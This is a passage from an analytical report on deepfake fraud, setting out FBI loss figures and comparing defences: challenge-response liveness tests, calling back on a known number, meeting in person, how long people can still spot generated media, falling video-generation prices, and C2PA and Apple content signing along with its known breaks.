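| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |

Business email compromise covers fake payment requests to companies, including those made with cloned voices. Victims lost just over $5 million to calls that imitate a relative in distress, which are counted in the romance category. They lost most of the money to investment fraud, where criminals often use chat software and fabricated celebrity videos, neither of which has to work live.

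These figures probably understate live impersonation, because victims can report AI only if they notice it. If the New York charges are correct, one group took an average of at least $43 million a year, more than the FBI's 2025 total for AI-related business email compromise, although some of its victims may have been outside the United States or may never have filed a complaint. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that AI-enabled fraud actually cost $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation's estimates for all online crime and for cryptocurrency fraud are also about seven times the FBI's, so the $6.3 billion looks like the FBI's figure scaled up, with no new evidence about AI.

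### Asking the caller to do something difficult

A recipient can ask the caller to do something that is easy for a person but that generators still render badly, a method called challenge and response. *DF-Captcha* (2022) proposed it for suspicious calls, with examples such as turning around or pressing on the nose. Software then examines only the response. The method would expose prepared footage, however good, because a recording cannot respond to a request chosen at random during the call.

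In *PITCH*, Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) tested whether fake voices are easier to detect when speakers have to perform tasks. They recorded 100 people doing 20 tasks, such as whispering, speaking with a cupped hand over the mouth or talking over music, and made 1.6 million fakes with voice-cloning software. Their detector had an AUC of 0.56 on ordinary speech, barely better than guessing, and 0.887 on the ten best tasks.

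Listeners did better with the software's help, but not as well as the software alone. On a harder set of clips, they were right 72.6% of the time unaided and 79.4% when they could see the software's verdict. Using the software's answer whenever a listener was unsure raised this to 84.5%. The software alone scored 87.7%, so on accuracy alone a call centre would have done best to leave the listeners out. Mittal and colleagues kept them in because they wanted a person to control the decision.

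In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) ran 108 live video sessions with six volunteers. The volunteers appeared as themselves in 36 sessions and wore another person's face in the other 72, using one of two public face-swapping tools. In each session they sat still for two seconds, then performed five to nine random actions. A detector that had never been trained on either tool had an AUC of 0.878 for sitting still and 0.988 for the average over the actions.

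Some of that improvement probably comes from averaging over more footage, regardless of what the caller does. The table shows the AUC for single actions, which don't have this advantage.

| What the caller did | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sat still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changed expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turned or leaned the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covered part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
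| Two actions at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

With six volunteers, most of these differences could be chance. The clearest difference is that covering part of the face made FaceFusion's fakes harder to detect than sitting still did. Firc and colleagues suspect that the tool now handles hands in front of a face, but their experiment could not confirm this.

The complete system, which also required callers to finish each action in time, let through two of the 72 impostors and turned away four of the 36 genuine users (11.1%). With so few sessions, the true rate for genuine users could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 26%. The researchers left out sessions that timed out, so the system may turn away genuine users more often than this result suggests. A bank that turned away 11.1% of a million genuine callers would have to deal with 111,000 people some other way.

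Software can also look for signs of a deepfake without asking the caller to do anything. Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz (2025), in *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking*, estimated which part of the screen a caller was looking at and identified deepfakes with 82% accuracy. In the Brno experiment, impostors took longer to complete each action, typically 3.6 or 4.0 seconds compared with 3.1 for genuine users. The delay alone gave an AUC of 0.732 and should shrink as generators speed up.

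### How long a challenge stays useful

The voice tasks lost their effectiveness quickly. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* proposed nine of them in January 2023, and by February 2024 Mittal and colleagues reported that a newer voice converter had made six ineffective. They were proposing a larger set of tasks, which gave them a reason to emphasise the failures. Still, thirteen months is short even compared with the two or three years that most kinds of CAPTCHA lasted before a first serious break. Covering the face stayed useful for longer. It exposed the face swaps of 2022, but by October 2026 it no longer helped against one of the two tools tested.

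*DF-Captcha* argued that defenders would still stay ahead, because a forger has to collect examples of many unrelated actions and render all of them well, while a defender only has to think of one more. This argument was stronger in 2022, when a typical face swapper was trained on pictures of faces. The newest ones start from general video models already trained on large collections of varied footage. FaceFusion, by contrast, swaps each frame separately with an older type of model, so the AUC of 0.988 may not hold for the systems that appeared in 2026.

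Defenders can replace a task once fakes can pass it, provided somebody keeps testing tasks against current tools, as Firc and colleagues recommend. A bank could pay for that testing, but a father on the phone with someone who sounds like his daughter has no way of knowing which requests still work. If he makes an outdated request and the fake passes, he will be more convinced than if he had not asked.

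### Face checks on accounts and in job interviews

Dating apps use a similar check when people join. Tinder requires new users in the United States to record a video selfie, which software examines for signs of a live person. Tinder also stores an encrypted code derived from the face to detect when several accounts use the same one. *Assume Everyone Is AI Until Proven Otherwise* (Kwok, 2026) repeats Tinder's claim that reports of bad actors fell by 40% in markets with the check. No independent figure supports this claim, and other changes to the app may have contributed to the drop.

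Kwok's article also cites an experiment by Humanity Protocol, an identity-verification company with a stake in the subject. The company's fake profiles, run with tools costing $20 a month, talked to 296 real users, 40 of whom agreed to a date. The company doesn't name the major dating platform it used, so the result can't be treated as a test of Tinder's check.

The stored code may outlast the liveness test. A scammer banned from Tinder can open a new email account in a minute but has only one real face, so the check deters him. That works only while the app can tell his real face from a generated one, because otherwise he can use a new face for each account.

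Employers encounter fake applicants in online interviews. The FBI describes applicants whose lips did not match their words, or whose coughs could be heard but not seen. It records $12.6 million in losses for AI-related employment complaints, but that total is a poor measure of the harm from fake applicants because it probably includes job seekers cheated by fake employers. The FBI also notes that fake applicants mostly seem to want access to company networks, and the harm from that may never appear as a payment.

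Some employers have gone back to interviewing candidates in person. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the company would bring back at least one in-person interview. He was more concerned about candidates secretly using AI to answer technical questions than about candidates faking their faces, though meeting in person makes both harder.

### Confirming the request through another channel

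Every method so far examines the call itself. Frankovits and Mirsky (2023) argued in *Discussion Paper* that voice and video calls "can not longer be trusted based on content alone". The recipient can instead check the request by calling back on a number they already have, because someone impersonating a finance director, even with a flawless fake, cannot answer her phone. The Arup employee learned of the fraud this way when he spoke to head office, but the money had already gone.

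The contact details for the second channel must not come from the caller. The bank employee in the New York case had a lawyer he could call, and placing the call himself could have made him feel safer, but the lawyer's name had come with the request. Secrecy is the other danger, because a person who believes he has signed a nondisclosure agreement may not call anyone. A company can guard against this with a rule that payments above a certain size must be confirmed, even if they are confidential.

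A criminal who controls the second channel can defeat the check, for example through a SIM swap, in which he gets a phone company to move somebody's number to his own SIM card. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025, with losses of $17.4 million, compared with 24,768 complaints and $3.05 billion for business email compromise. Better generators may help a criminal deceive a phone company's staff, but whether the swap succeeds depends on the company's procedures, not on how real his voice sounds to the victim.

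Calling back is also cheap when the sums are large. If a company confirms 10,000 payments a year, and each confirmation takes two people five minutes at $60 an hour, it spends $100,000 a year. Preventing one loss the size of Arup's every 250 years would cover that cost. Calling back is harder to apply to large volumes of low-value calls. Mittal and colleagues accept that families can often protect themselves by ringing back or asking personal questions, but note that call centres handle millions of calls a day. A call centre may not have a reliable number for every customer, and a customer may be calling because she has lost her phone.

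### What meeting in person costs

An in-person meeting is the only form of contact compared here that a generator cannot fake at all. An impostor has to be there, which limits him to one victim at a time and exposes him to arrest, and better software changes neither of these. But a meeting proves only that a person came. In 2025 the FBI received about 725 complaints about fraudsters who sent couriers to collect gold or cash from victims, with losses of $311.8 million, or about $430,000 per complaint. Victims trusted the couriers because of earlier phone calls. A stranger's presence is useful evidence of identity only when combined with something else, such as a passport or a colleague who knows him.

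Meeting candidates in person adds travel costs. If an employer shortlists 20 people and each trip costs $600, meeting them all costs $12,000, while meeting only the person it intends to hire costs $600. That single meeting lets the employer check an identity document and see whether the same person appeared on screen, but it doesn't reveal whether the other 19 had secret help. An employer worried about cheating therefore has to meet people earlier and pay more.

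Requiring in-person meetings or live checks can exclude honest people. A candidate who lives in another country, cares for a relative or cannot travel because of a disability may drop out when a company insists on meeting in person. Somebody with a stiff neck may fail a live check that asks them to turn their head, and somebody with a damaged voice may be unable to whisper when asked. The six volunteers in the Brno experiment were all from one broad ethnic group, so the experiment could not show whether the system rejects genuine users from some groups more often than others.

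## How long does a medium's advantage last?

No software can fake a meeting in person, but generators have been catching up in every other medium that people turn to when they doubt a message. The dates of the tests and frauds described so far allow a rough estimate of how long each medium's advantage lasts. The answer depends on where the clock starts and stops:

- The clock starts when the public can first use a generator whose output an inattentive person might take for real.
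- For viewers and listeners, it stops when untrained people score within five points of chance.
- For fraud, it stops when a public authority counts losses of at least $100 million in a year from fakes in that medium.

Both thresholds are arbitrary.

### A timeline by medium

Most of the start dates are product releases. In February 2019, Nvidia published StyleGAN, which makes portraits of people who do not exist. Midjourney opened to the public in July 2022, ChatGPT in November 2022 and ElevenLabs in January 2023.

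The start for video is harder to place. *The Turing Reel*, a January 2026 study by Runway, which sells video generators, dates the first publicly available text-to-video model, Runway's own Gen-2, to early 2023. But it also says that models from two years before the study took several minutes to make a few seconds of choppy, pixelated footage, so a passable generator probably arrived in 2024.

Runway tested a newer model, Gen-4.5, by having it animate the first frames of real clips. The company then showed each of 1,043 people ten real and ten generated five-second clips, and they classified 57.1% correctly. Runway stresses that fewer than 10% of them could tell the difference, which it defines as getting at least 15 of the 20 right. But if everyone had the same 57.1% chance on each clip, about 8% would reach 15 by luck, so the result doesn't identify a group of skilled viewers.

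Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid reported in 2022 that people scored 48% when judging whether portraits were real or made by StyleGAN's successor. Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI-Generated Images Now Nearly Indistinguishable From Real Photos* describes four experiments with faces made by ChatGPT and DALL·E, including some of celebrities. People struggled to recognise the synthetic faces even when they knew the person or had another photo to compare.

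| Medium | Start | People within five points of chance | Time taken | Fraud of $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | November 2022 | By October 2024 (52%, Diel and colleagues) | Under 2 years | 2025, combined with recorded video |
| Faces | February 2019 | 2022 (48%, Nightingale and Farid) | 3 years | No figure |
| General images | July 2022 | Between October 2024 (50%, Conjointly) and 2025 (54%, Das) | 2 to 3 years | No figure |
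| Recorded voice | January 2023 | Not reached: 64% in 2025 (Barrington and colleagues) | Over 2 years | Not in the FBI's 2025 count |
| Recorded video | 2023 or 2024 | Nearly reached: 57% in January 2026 (Runway) | Over 2 years | 2025, combined with text |
| Live video | By January 2023 | No figure | Unknown | Not in the FBI's 2025 count |

The fraud column is weak because the FBI sorts AI-related losses by type of crime, not by medium. The $632 million lost to AI-related investment fraud in 2025, for example, includes both text and video scams. Losses may also have passed $100 million before the FBI's first count.

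The timing of another kind of misuse, misleading posts on X, is better documented. In data that Chrysidis and colleagues collected from the platform, the number of AI-generated images that drew a corrective note rose from 1,524 in 2023 to 5,520 in 2025. Surges often came after a new generator was released or an existing one was opened to free users, and notes about synthetic video spiked after Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 came out. Part of the growth reflects the notes system, which didn't fully support images until May 2023. But the timing suggests that people start misusing a generator when it becomes easy to get, even if viewers can still spot its output.

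Viewers may not notice when the advantage ends. Conjointly found that accuracy in telling real images from AI-generated ones fell to chance between June 2023 and October 2024. Over the same period, the share of Americans who felt confident or extremely confident that they could tell the difference rose from 31% to 42%, and it was still 42% in September 2025.

### How fast the margin halves

Another way to measure the decline is to ask how long people's margin over chance takes to halve. If the margin falls from M₀ to M₁ over t months at a steady rate, the halving time is:

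t ÷ log₂(M₀ ÷ M₁)

For images, the margin fell from 21 points on early Midjourney pictures to 4 points on pictures from models released since 2025. It therefore halved about 2.4 times (log₂(21/4)) in roughly 36 months, or once every 15 months. The table shows halving times, calculated the same way, for two of the detectors that Chrysidis and colleagues tested on images from X, and how long each margin would take to shrink from its starting value to five points.

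| Who judged the images | Margin at start | Margin at end | Period | Halving time | Time to reach 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21 | 4 | 3 years | 15 months | 2.6 years |
| RINE, a specialised detector | 24.2 | 4.0 | 2.5 years | 12 months | 2.2 years |
| Gemma 3, a general-purpose model | 25.4 | 15.4 | 2.5 years | 3.4 years | 8.1 years |

Each row uses only two measurements, and small errors can noticeably change the halving time when the final margin is small. If people's true score on recent images were 53% or 55% instead of 54%, the halving time would be 13 or 17 months, respectively.

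The calculation also assumes that the margin shrinks by the same proportion each month. If Gemma 3's margin instead shrank by the same number of points each year, it would reach five points after about five years rather than eight. The assumption makes little difference for people and RINE, since both had almost no margin left by the end.

The test sets differ too. The figure for people compares early Midjourney with a mixture of later generators, while the detectors were tested on synthetic images that received notes on X in each half-year. If Gemma 3's training data included some of the older images, its decline looks faster than it was. Neither detector was updated during the period. Updates would probably have slowed the loss.

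No test has measured video or voice in the same way at two dates far enough apart to give a halving time. If margins on video shrink as fast as they did on images, Runway's 7-point margin would fall to 5 points by about September 2026. The 12.5-point margin that Xue and colleagues measured in November 2025 would fall to 5 points in mid-2027, or in 2030 at Gemma 3's rate. The 14-point margin on cloned voices would fall to 5 points in 2027 at the rate for images.

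A 2026 result fits the earlier dates. The reviewers who judged fabricated crisis footage averaged 56% accuracy on real clips and clips from Seedance 2.0. This score counts "uncertain" answers as wrong, so their margin over chance was probably somewhat larger than six points.

### Are the intervals getting shorter?

Accuracy at detecting synthetic faces and general images fell to chance in two to three years, about as long as most kinds of CAPTCHA lasted before a first serious break. The time needed to break a CAPTCHA almost completely seemed to shorten, though partly because the newer puzzles haven't existed long enough to show a slow break.

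There is no such shortening across media. Faces kept their advantage for three years, counting from a 2019 generator, and general images kept theirs for two to three, counting from a 2022 one. More than two years after ElevenLabs opened, cloned voices still had a margin of 14 points, and if the projection to 2027 is right, their advantage will have lasted more than four years. Recorded video's would last between two and four and a half years, depending mostly on whether Gen-2 counts as passable. On these figures, harder media have kept their advantage for an extra year or two.

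Individual tricks can stop working while the medium as a whole keeps some of its advantage. Image spam and most of the voice tasks for exposing fake callers worked for only about a year, and a single sign of authenticity, such as a cough, may become unreliable as quickly.

### What a second of fake video costs

Price determines when bulk forgery becomes profitable, and the price of synthetic video has fallen sharply since 2025. 钛媒体's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*, a Chinese trade article from October 2026, describes a price war among Chinese companies. The table converts Chinese prices at seven yuan to the dollar.

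| Generator | Date | Price per second |
|---|---|---|
| Google Veo 3, with sound | July 2025 | $0.75 |
| ByteDance Seedance 2.0 Mini | June 2026 | about $0.07 |
| Kuaishou Kling | October 2026 | about $0.13 |
| Shengshu Vidu Q4 Preview | October 2026 | from about $0.01 (introductory offer) |
| Google Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | November 2026 | $0.07 |
| OpenAI Sora 2 | November 2026 | $0.10 |

Veo 3 was Google's best model when it launched and Flash is a cheaper line, so the tenfold price drop between them overstates how much the price of the best quality has fallen. gen-ai.news' *Google Releases Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026) reports a like-for-like price cut of about 30% from the previous version.

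Some prices have gone up. ByteDance charges about 50% more for Seedance 2.5 than for Seedance 2.0. 程 (2026) reports in *涨价与降价并存* that a 15-second clip on ByteDance's consumer app went from about $0.09 to as much as $0.72 during the spring because the company was short of computing power. On the first day Seedance 2.0 was open to everyone, customers queued for eight to ten hours.

*Sora 2 Costs Ten Cents a Second* (2026) explains that the list price leaves out failed attempts, so the real price is the list price multiplied by the number of tries. According to 钛媒体, eight out of ten clips were unusable a year earlier, and some studios employed people just to generate clips and pick out the good ones. The article quotes a brokerage's estimate that up to 90% of Seedance 2.0's clips are usable at the first attempt, compared with a previous industry average of about 20%.

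The 90% figure looks a little high for clips with speech. ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that the company's own evaluators rated 98% of clips usable for motion but only 84% usable for following instructions about sound, so at most 84% could be usable on both.

Whether a scam is profitable can depend on the success rate. Suppose the bulk scammer in the earlier example, who takes $5 per target on average, wants a 30-second personalised video for each target. At $0.07 a second, one attempt costs $2.10. If 20% of attempts are usable, each usable video costs $10.50 on average and he loses money. At the same price per second, if 84% are usable, each costs $2.50 and he doubles his money.

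Sellers' prices may soon matter less. *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that a model with open weights, which anyone can download and run, now ranks among the top three in blind comparisons by human raters. A criminal could run such a model on hijacked computers, as spammers did with their mailing software, and no company could refuse the criminal's requests or close their account.

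### What video generators still get wrong

Three kinds of footage remain harder to fake than a short clip.

**Long takes.** Seedance 2.0, released in February 2026, makes clips of 4 to 15 seconds. By late September, Kling 4.0 could make 30-second clips, and gen-ai.news gives 15 to 30 seconds as the usual length in November. If the maximum kept doubling every eight months, a single five-minute take would be possible around the end of 2028, though two dates are weak evidence for a trend. A forger can join clips or have a model extend one, but he has to hide each join. Footage of one talking face is easier to generate, and a live system from 2026 keeps it stable for ten minutes. The protection therefore applies mainly to long, unbroken shots in which the camera moves through a changing scene.

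To fake footage of one event filmed by several strangers from different places, a forger has to make every person, vehicle and shadow match across all the clips. ByteDance Seed says that keeping several subjects consistent is an unsolved problem even within one clip. The forger would also have to post the clips from accounts that look unconnected.

Synthetic media can get local detail wrong in ways that somebody can check. Seedance 2.0 still makes mistakes when reproducing written text, such as a shop sign. Detail can also be convincing but wrong. Chrysidis and colleagues show a synthetic image posted on X in which a building did not match satellite pictures of the supposed location. Better-looking output does not fix that kind of error, because the generator needs information about what the real place looks like. A forger can supply that information by starting from a real photograph of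 the street, and in the crisis-footage study, software caught fewer fakes made that way.

These weaknesses help newsrooms and investigators more than private individuals. A father with one 20-second clip of his daughter has no second camera angle to compare, and he is unlikely to check the shop signs behind her.

### Do laboratory clips exaggerate the loss?

Researchers often choose realistic fakes for their studies. Xue and colleagues screened their synthetic clips for realism, tested 58 candidate videos on 100 people and used the results to pick the final 42. Viewers outside the laboratory see many unconvincing fakes, and may hear a wrong accent or read a comment from someone who was at the event.

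Community Notes give some support to this objection. Notes on AI-generated videos were more likely than notes on other misleading videos to win agreement from users with different views, and raters found 81% of them helpful, compared with 71% for the other categories. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that current synthetic videos may still contain flaws that people can point to. But the typical first note on a synthetic video arrived 11.3 hours after the post, when many viewers had already seen the clip, compared with 9.1 hours for real footage with a false caption.

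Laboratory tests also overstate how well viewers detect fakes, because participants are looking for them and real forgers discard their failures. Runway generated each clip once and kept every result, and viewers still scored only 57%.

Most of these tests also used untrained people, and training can restore part of a lost advantage. In June 2026, researchers at the Australian National University reported that teaching people to pay attention to six features nearly doubled their accuracy at spotting synthetic faces (Macdonald, 2026, *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces*). Accuracy was nearly perfect in some cases (Yildirim, 2026, *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*). Untrained people had fallen to chance on faces four years earlier. The intelligence analysts whose accuracy rose by nine points had only half an hour of teaching, according to *Generative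 AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*.

The laboratory dates are therefore roughly right for untrained people who look carefully at one short clip. A medium's advantage ends sooner for people who aren't expecting a fake, and later for trained viewers and for footage that many people examine together.

### Can past intervals predict later ones?

Only three media have reached the five-point threshold, so the estimate rests on very few cases. Each medium was also hard to generate for a different reason. Live video, for example, was hard partly because generators were slow, and no one could have predicted from the history of still images when they would speed up.

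Intervals may get shorter because a new video model can build on years of work on images, and developers know more about what gives their output away. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Perceived Fakeness in AI-Generated Videos via Multimodal LLMs*, marked where and when people noticed flaws in 3,300 synthetic videos and trained a model to find such flaws. They describe it as a reward model, which automatically scores a generator's output during training. Developers can use any reliable list of visible flaws for the same purpose, including the six features of synthetic faces.

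Intervals could also lengthen. Generated video's remaining weaknesses are inconsistency over time and mismatches with real places, and both may take longer to fix than blurry hands did. Computing power is also limited, and ByteDance's price rises show that demand can exceed it.

### A range, and what would change it

For untrained people judging one short item from a stranger, a medium's advantage probably lasts two to five years after the first passable public generator appears. Text's advantage may have lasted less time. The two-year figure comes from general images and the five-year figure from the projections for cloned voices. Most of that period has passed for recorded video, and on the central projection, people's accuracy in judging it will be within five points of chance by mid-2027, if it isn't already.

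Fraud against valuable targets starts much earlier. Arup lost $25.6 million in January 2024, two years before Runway found that viewers were close to chance at telling real video from generated video. Bulk fraud with short clips is probably already profitable at 2026 prices.

The advantage would last longer if people:

- asked for longer, unbroken footage or for recordings from several independent cameras
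- compared what they saw with maps, satellite pictures or other outside records
- learned current signs of synthetic media, and kept relearning them
- retrained detectors whenever a new generator became popular

A medium's advantage would end sooner if the best models had open weights, if forgers usually started from real photographs, or if developers trained generators directly against the flaws that people notice. A shortage of computing power could delay bulk forgery by keeping prices up, but it would do little to protect an individual target like Arup's employee.

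## Does signing real recordings last longer than relying on difficulty?

Signing real recordings is meant to keep working as generators improve, because it doesn't depend on how a recording looks. A camera attaches a cryptographic signature to each file, and software can then check where the file came from. Mosseri expected camera makers to adopt signing, and several have.

Most signing systems follow a standard that the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) released in January 2022. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic had founded the coalition in February 2021. It uses the name Content Credential for a file's provenance, meaning a verifiable record of where the file came from and how people have edited it.

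### How a Content Credential works

A digital signature needs a pair of keys, which are very large numbers. The owner signs with the private key and keeps it secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can practically work out the private key from the public key.

Suppose a woman photographs a warehouse fire with a phone that signs its pictures. Under the current standard, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), the process goes roughly like this:

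1. The phone already holds a private key. A certificate authority, an organisation that checks who controls a key, has issued a certificate linking the matching public key to the camera app.
2. When she takes the photo, the phone runs it through a hash function, the kind of calculation that Hashcash used. Changing a single pixel afterwards would give a completely different hash.
3. The phone writes a list of statements about the photo, such as the camera model and the fact that a camera created the file. The hash goes on the list too.
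4. The phone signs the list with its private key and embeds it in the photo file. The signed list is called a manifest.
5. If she crops the photo, the editing software adds a new manifest with a new hash and its own signature. The new manifest names the original photo as an "ingredient" and refers back to the original manifest.
6. A viewer's software recalculates the hash, compares it with the one in the newest manifest and checks the signature. It then traces the certificate to the authority that issued it and looks for that authority on C2PA's trust list.

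Content credentials use the same type of certificate that web browsers use to check websites. C2PA (2025), a paper from the coalition's technical group, explains that any certificate authority that meets the coalition's rules can join the trust list, and that each certificate records how secure the signing product is. An independent time-stamping service can confirm that the file existed at a certain time. Without a time-stamp, the credential stops being valid when the certificate expires.

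Real pictures sometimes fail the check. *Sample Content from Verified News Publishers*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, links to a photo that the Canadian broadcaster CBC signed with an older certificate, which no longer validates.

### What a valid signature proves

If the check succeeds, the viewer knows that a particular key signed the file, that nobody has changed it since, and that an authority on the list linked the key to a particular product. C2PA's paper warns that credentials don't verify that the recorded history is true. The woman could have set the fire herself, or photographed a different warehouse from the one in her caption.

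Most misleading image posts on X use real media with a false caption. A signature can help when the caption gives a false date. If someone reposts a photo of a 2024 flood as yesterday's, a signed timestamp shows when it was taken, provided that the original camera signed the photo and the platform displays the date.

Edits weaken the guarantee because a viewer's software can compare the file only with the hash in the newest manifest. Earlier versions of the picture are usually unavailable, so the viewer relies on the editing software to have checked the previous version and recorded its own changes accurately. If a compromised program removes a person from the photo but records only a crop, the credential will look valid. Apple (2026) raises this objection in the technical description of its rival system and adds that the viewer has no way to detect such a failure.

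### What breaks a signature

A better generator doesn't help a forger produce a valid signature. He could try to make a fake with the same hash as a signed photo, but a 256-bit hash has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so he would need about that many attempts. Instead, he needs the signing key or a way to make somebody else's device sign the fake.

Nikon's experience shows how quickly someone can get a genuine signature on a fake image. Nikon released a signing function for its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* reproduces an email telling users that the company had confirmed a fault on 4 September, eight days later, and suspended the service. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), a photographer named Adam Horshack had got the camera to put a genuine signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying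 a plane, and the picture passed validation.

Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon decided to cancel every certificate it had issued, including those of honest photographers. Cancellation works only if each checking service looks for it. heise online's *Photo news* reports that other checking sites kept accepting Horshack's false images.

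Phones have had the same trouble. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026), published on 25 August 2026, includes an AI-generated image that C2PA's checks accept as an unedited photo from Google's Pixel Camera app, which has the highest security rating C2PA currently awards. Buchanan argues that nobody can realistically repair the phones already in use. Buchanan also thinks language models are one reason serious flaws in phone software now appear faster than Google can fix them. If that is right, better AI does threaten signatures, because it helps people break into the devices that hold the keys.

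Eight days is shorter than any kind of CAPTCHA lasted, but a broken signing system can be repaired. Nobody could make hands trustworthy evidence again once generators could draw them convincingly, whereas a camera maker can fix the flaw, issue new keys and cancel the old ones. Viewers with up-to-date software don't have to learn anything. How long signing lasts therefore depends on whether manufacturers can repair devices faster than forgers break them.

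### Signing inside the sensor

Apple designed its system, Apple Reference Image, so that a forger who takes over the phone's software still cannot sign a fake. Gregory (2026) describes how it works in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* He works for WITNESS, a human-rights organisation that has built its own capture apps, and Apple briefed him before the launch.

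Each camera sensor generates its own private key in the factory and never releases it. When the photographer switches to Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a state where its own software cannot alter the picture, and signs the raw pixels before they reach the rest of the phone. Apple calls the resulting file a secure digital negative. If the photographer later chooses to "develop" it, Apple's servers check the signature, turn the raw data into a viewable picture and sign that picture. The photographer can still edit the ordinary version of the photo, and anyone can compare it with the reference version.

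The system also limits how much a photographer can lie about when a photo was taken. The phone collects a signed time from Apple's servers about every 15 minutes, and another after each photo, so the photo must have been taken between two signed times. If the photographer has been out of range for two days, that window is at least two days long.

Apple also prepared for failures: it can revoke a single photo or every photo from one sensor, according to the company's explanation quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026). An AI model scores the raw data for signs that it did not come from a real Apple sensor, and Apple keeps the model's workings secret. Because this model is a detector, a forger may eventually learn to beat it, but he would first have to get past the sensor's signature.

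### Photographing a screen

A forger can also get a fake image signed without tampering with the camera, by photographing the image on a screen. For example, he can generate a picture of a burning warehouse, display it on a good monitor and photograph it with a phone that signs its photos. The phone signs with its own key, so he doesn't need to steal one. Every cryptographic check succeeds because the phone really did take that photograph.

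Developers raised this objection to Apple's system within days, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Gregory points out that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud analysis looks for photographed screens, though other capture apps have long done so.

For some still pictures, Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* combines a C2PA signature with a check that the subject was three-dimensional. This helps detect photographs of screens, which are flat even when the scene they show looks deep. A C2PA manifest can also include a depth map, which records how far away each part of the scene was. Depth is less informative when the subject is flat, such as a document, or so far away that all its parts are at nearly the same distance.

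A more ambitious proposal is for a phone to sign readings from several sensors together. Along with video, it would record its own movement, the sound, the light level, its location and the distance to objects in front of it. A model trained on ordinary recordings would learn how these readings normally relate to each other. Viewers could inspect the readings instead of relying only on the model's verdict.

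A clip may appear to have been filmed by someone running down a street. If a forger films it from a monitor with the phone on a tripod, the motion sensor records no running and the distance sensor records a flat surface about a metre away. To pass a check of this sensor data, the forger has to shake the phone in time with the picture and make the distance sensor detect a street.

The argument for the proposal is that each extra sensor multiplies the difficulty of passing off a fake as real. Suppose a filmed screen gets past the depth check 10% of the time, the motion check 20% and the sound check 30%. If the checks are independent, it gets past all three 0.6% of the time. But extra checks also reject more genuine recordings. If each check passes 98% of genuine recordings, three checks together pass 94% and six pass 89%.

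The multiplication also works only if the forger must beat each sensor separately. A forger who can feed false readings into the phone's software can supply them all at once, and a generator that models a three-dimensional scene could make the picture, depth and movement agree. He can also choose a scene that is easier to fake, such as security footage, where the camera doesn't move and the motion sensor would add little protection.

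The proposal is meant to stop someone with a laptop from faking a video of a former partner, not an intelligence agency. It could help a good deal against that, because few people would build a moving rig to make such a video. It would do less against a fake made for a mass audience, since the forger has to build the rig only once.

Signing still relies on difficulty, with or without extra sensors. A forger has to fool the camera instead of the viewer, which is harder and leaves physical evidence. Better displays and simulation may make this easier over time, and no sensor can reveal that the people in a scene are actors.

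### Who signs in late 2026

PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27* lists Leica, Sony, Nikon, Canon and Google's Pixel 10 as adopters of the C2PA standard. Apple uses its own system, so newsrooms need two tools to check both kinds of picture. PhotoWorkout expected about 1.5 billion iPhones to gain the feature, but Apple offers capture with it only on the two iPhone 18 Pro models (Apple, 2026), which went on sale on 18 September 2026.

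| Device | What it signs | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10 | Every photo from its camera app | A forged image passed as a Pixel Camera photo in August 2026 |
| Sony cameras (some models) | Still photos, with a check for flat screens | No video; individuals need a paid licence |
| Nikon Z6III | Photos, from August 2025 | Nikon suspended the service in September 2025 |
| iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max | Photos from the main camera in Reference mode | Users must switch it on; no capture in China or the EU at launch |

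Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony opened its service to individual photographers only in December 2026. Sony's service doesn't cover video and Apple's system covers only photographs, so neither helps people who turn to video when they doubt a photo. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard added support for live video, but only for broadcasts and streams, not video calls.

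C2PA (2026) reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have working applications. The coalition's paper five months earlier described it as an effort of over 300 organisations and individuals, so most of the 6,000 are probably affiliates. Neither number measures how many of the pictures people see are signed.

### What happens on upload

A signature is useful to viewers only if it reaches them. Platforms resize and compress what people post, which changes the file so that the hash no longer matches. C2PA acknowledges in its paper that platforms routinely remove or corrupt credentials in this way. Viewers can also lose them by accident. A reporter for The Decoder found that the download button for OpenAI's Sora kept a video's credentials, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them.

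Journalists have mostly tested whether platforms label synthetic files, which often carry the same kind of credential as signed real recordings. The Washington Post uploaded an AI video to eight platforms, and only YouTube added a warning, in the clip's description (article reprinted in the AI Incident Database). In October 2025 Indicator, a publication about online deception, made 516 posts and found that five large platforms repeatedly failed to label synthetic content.

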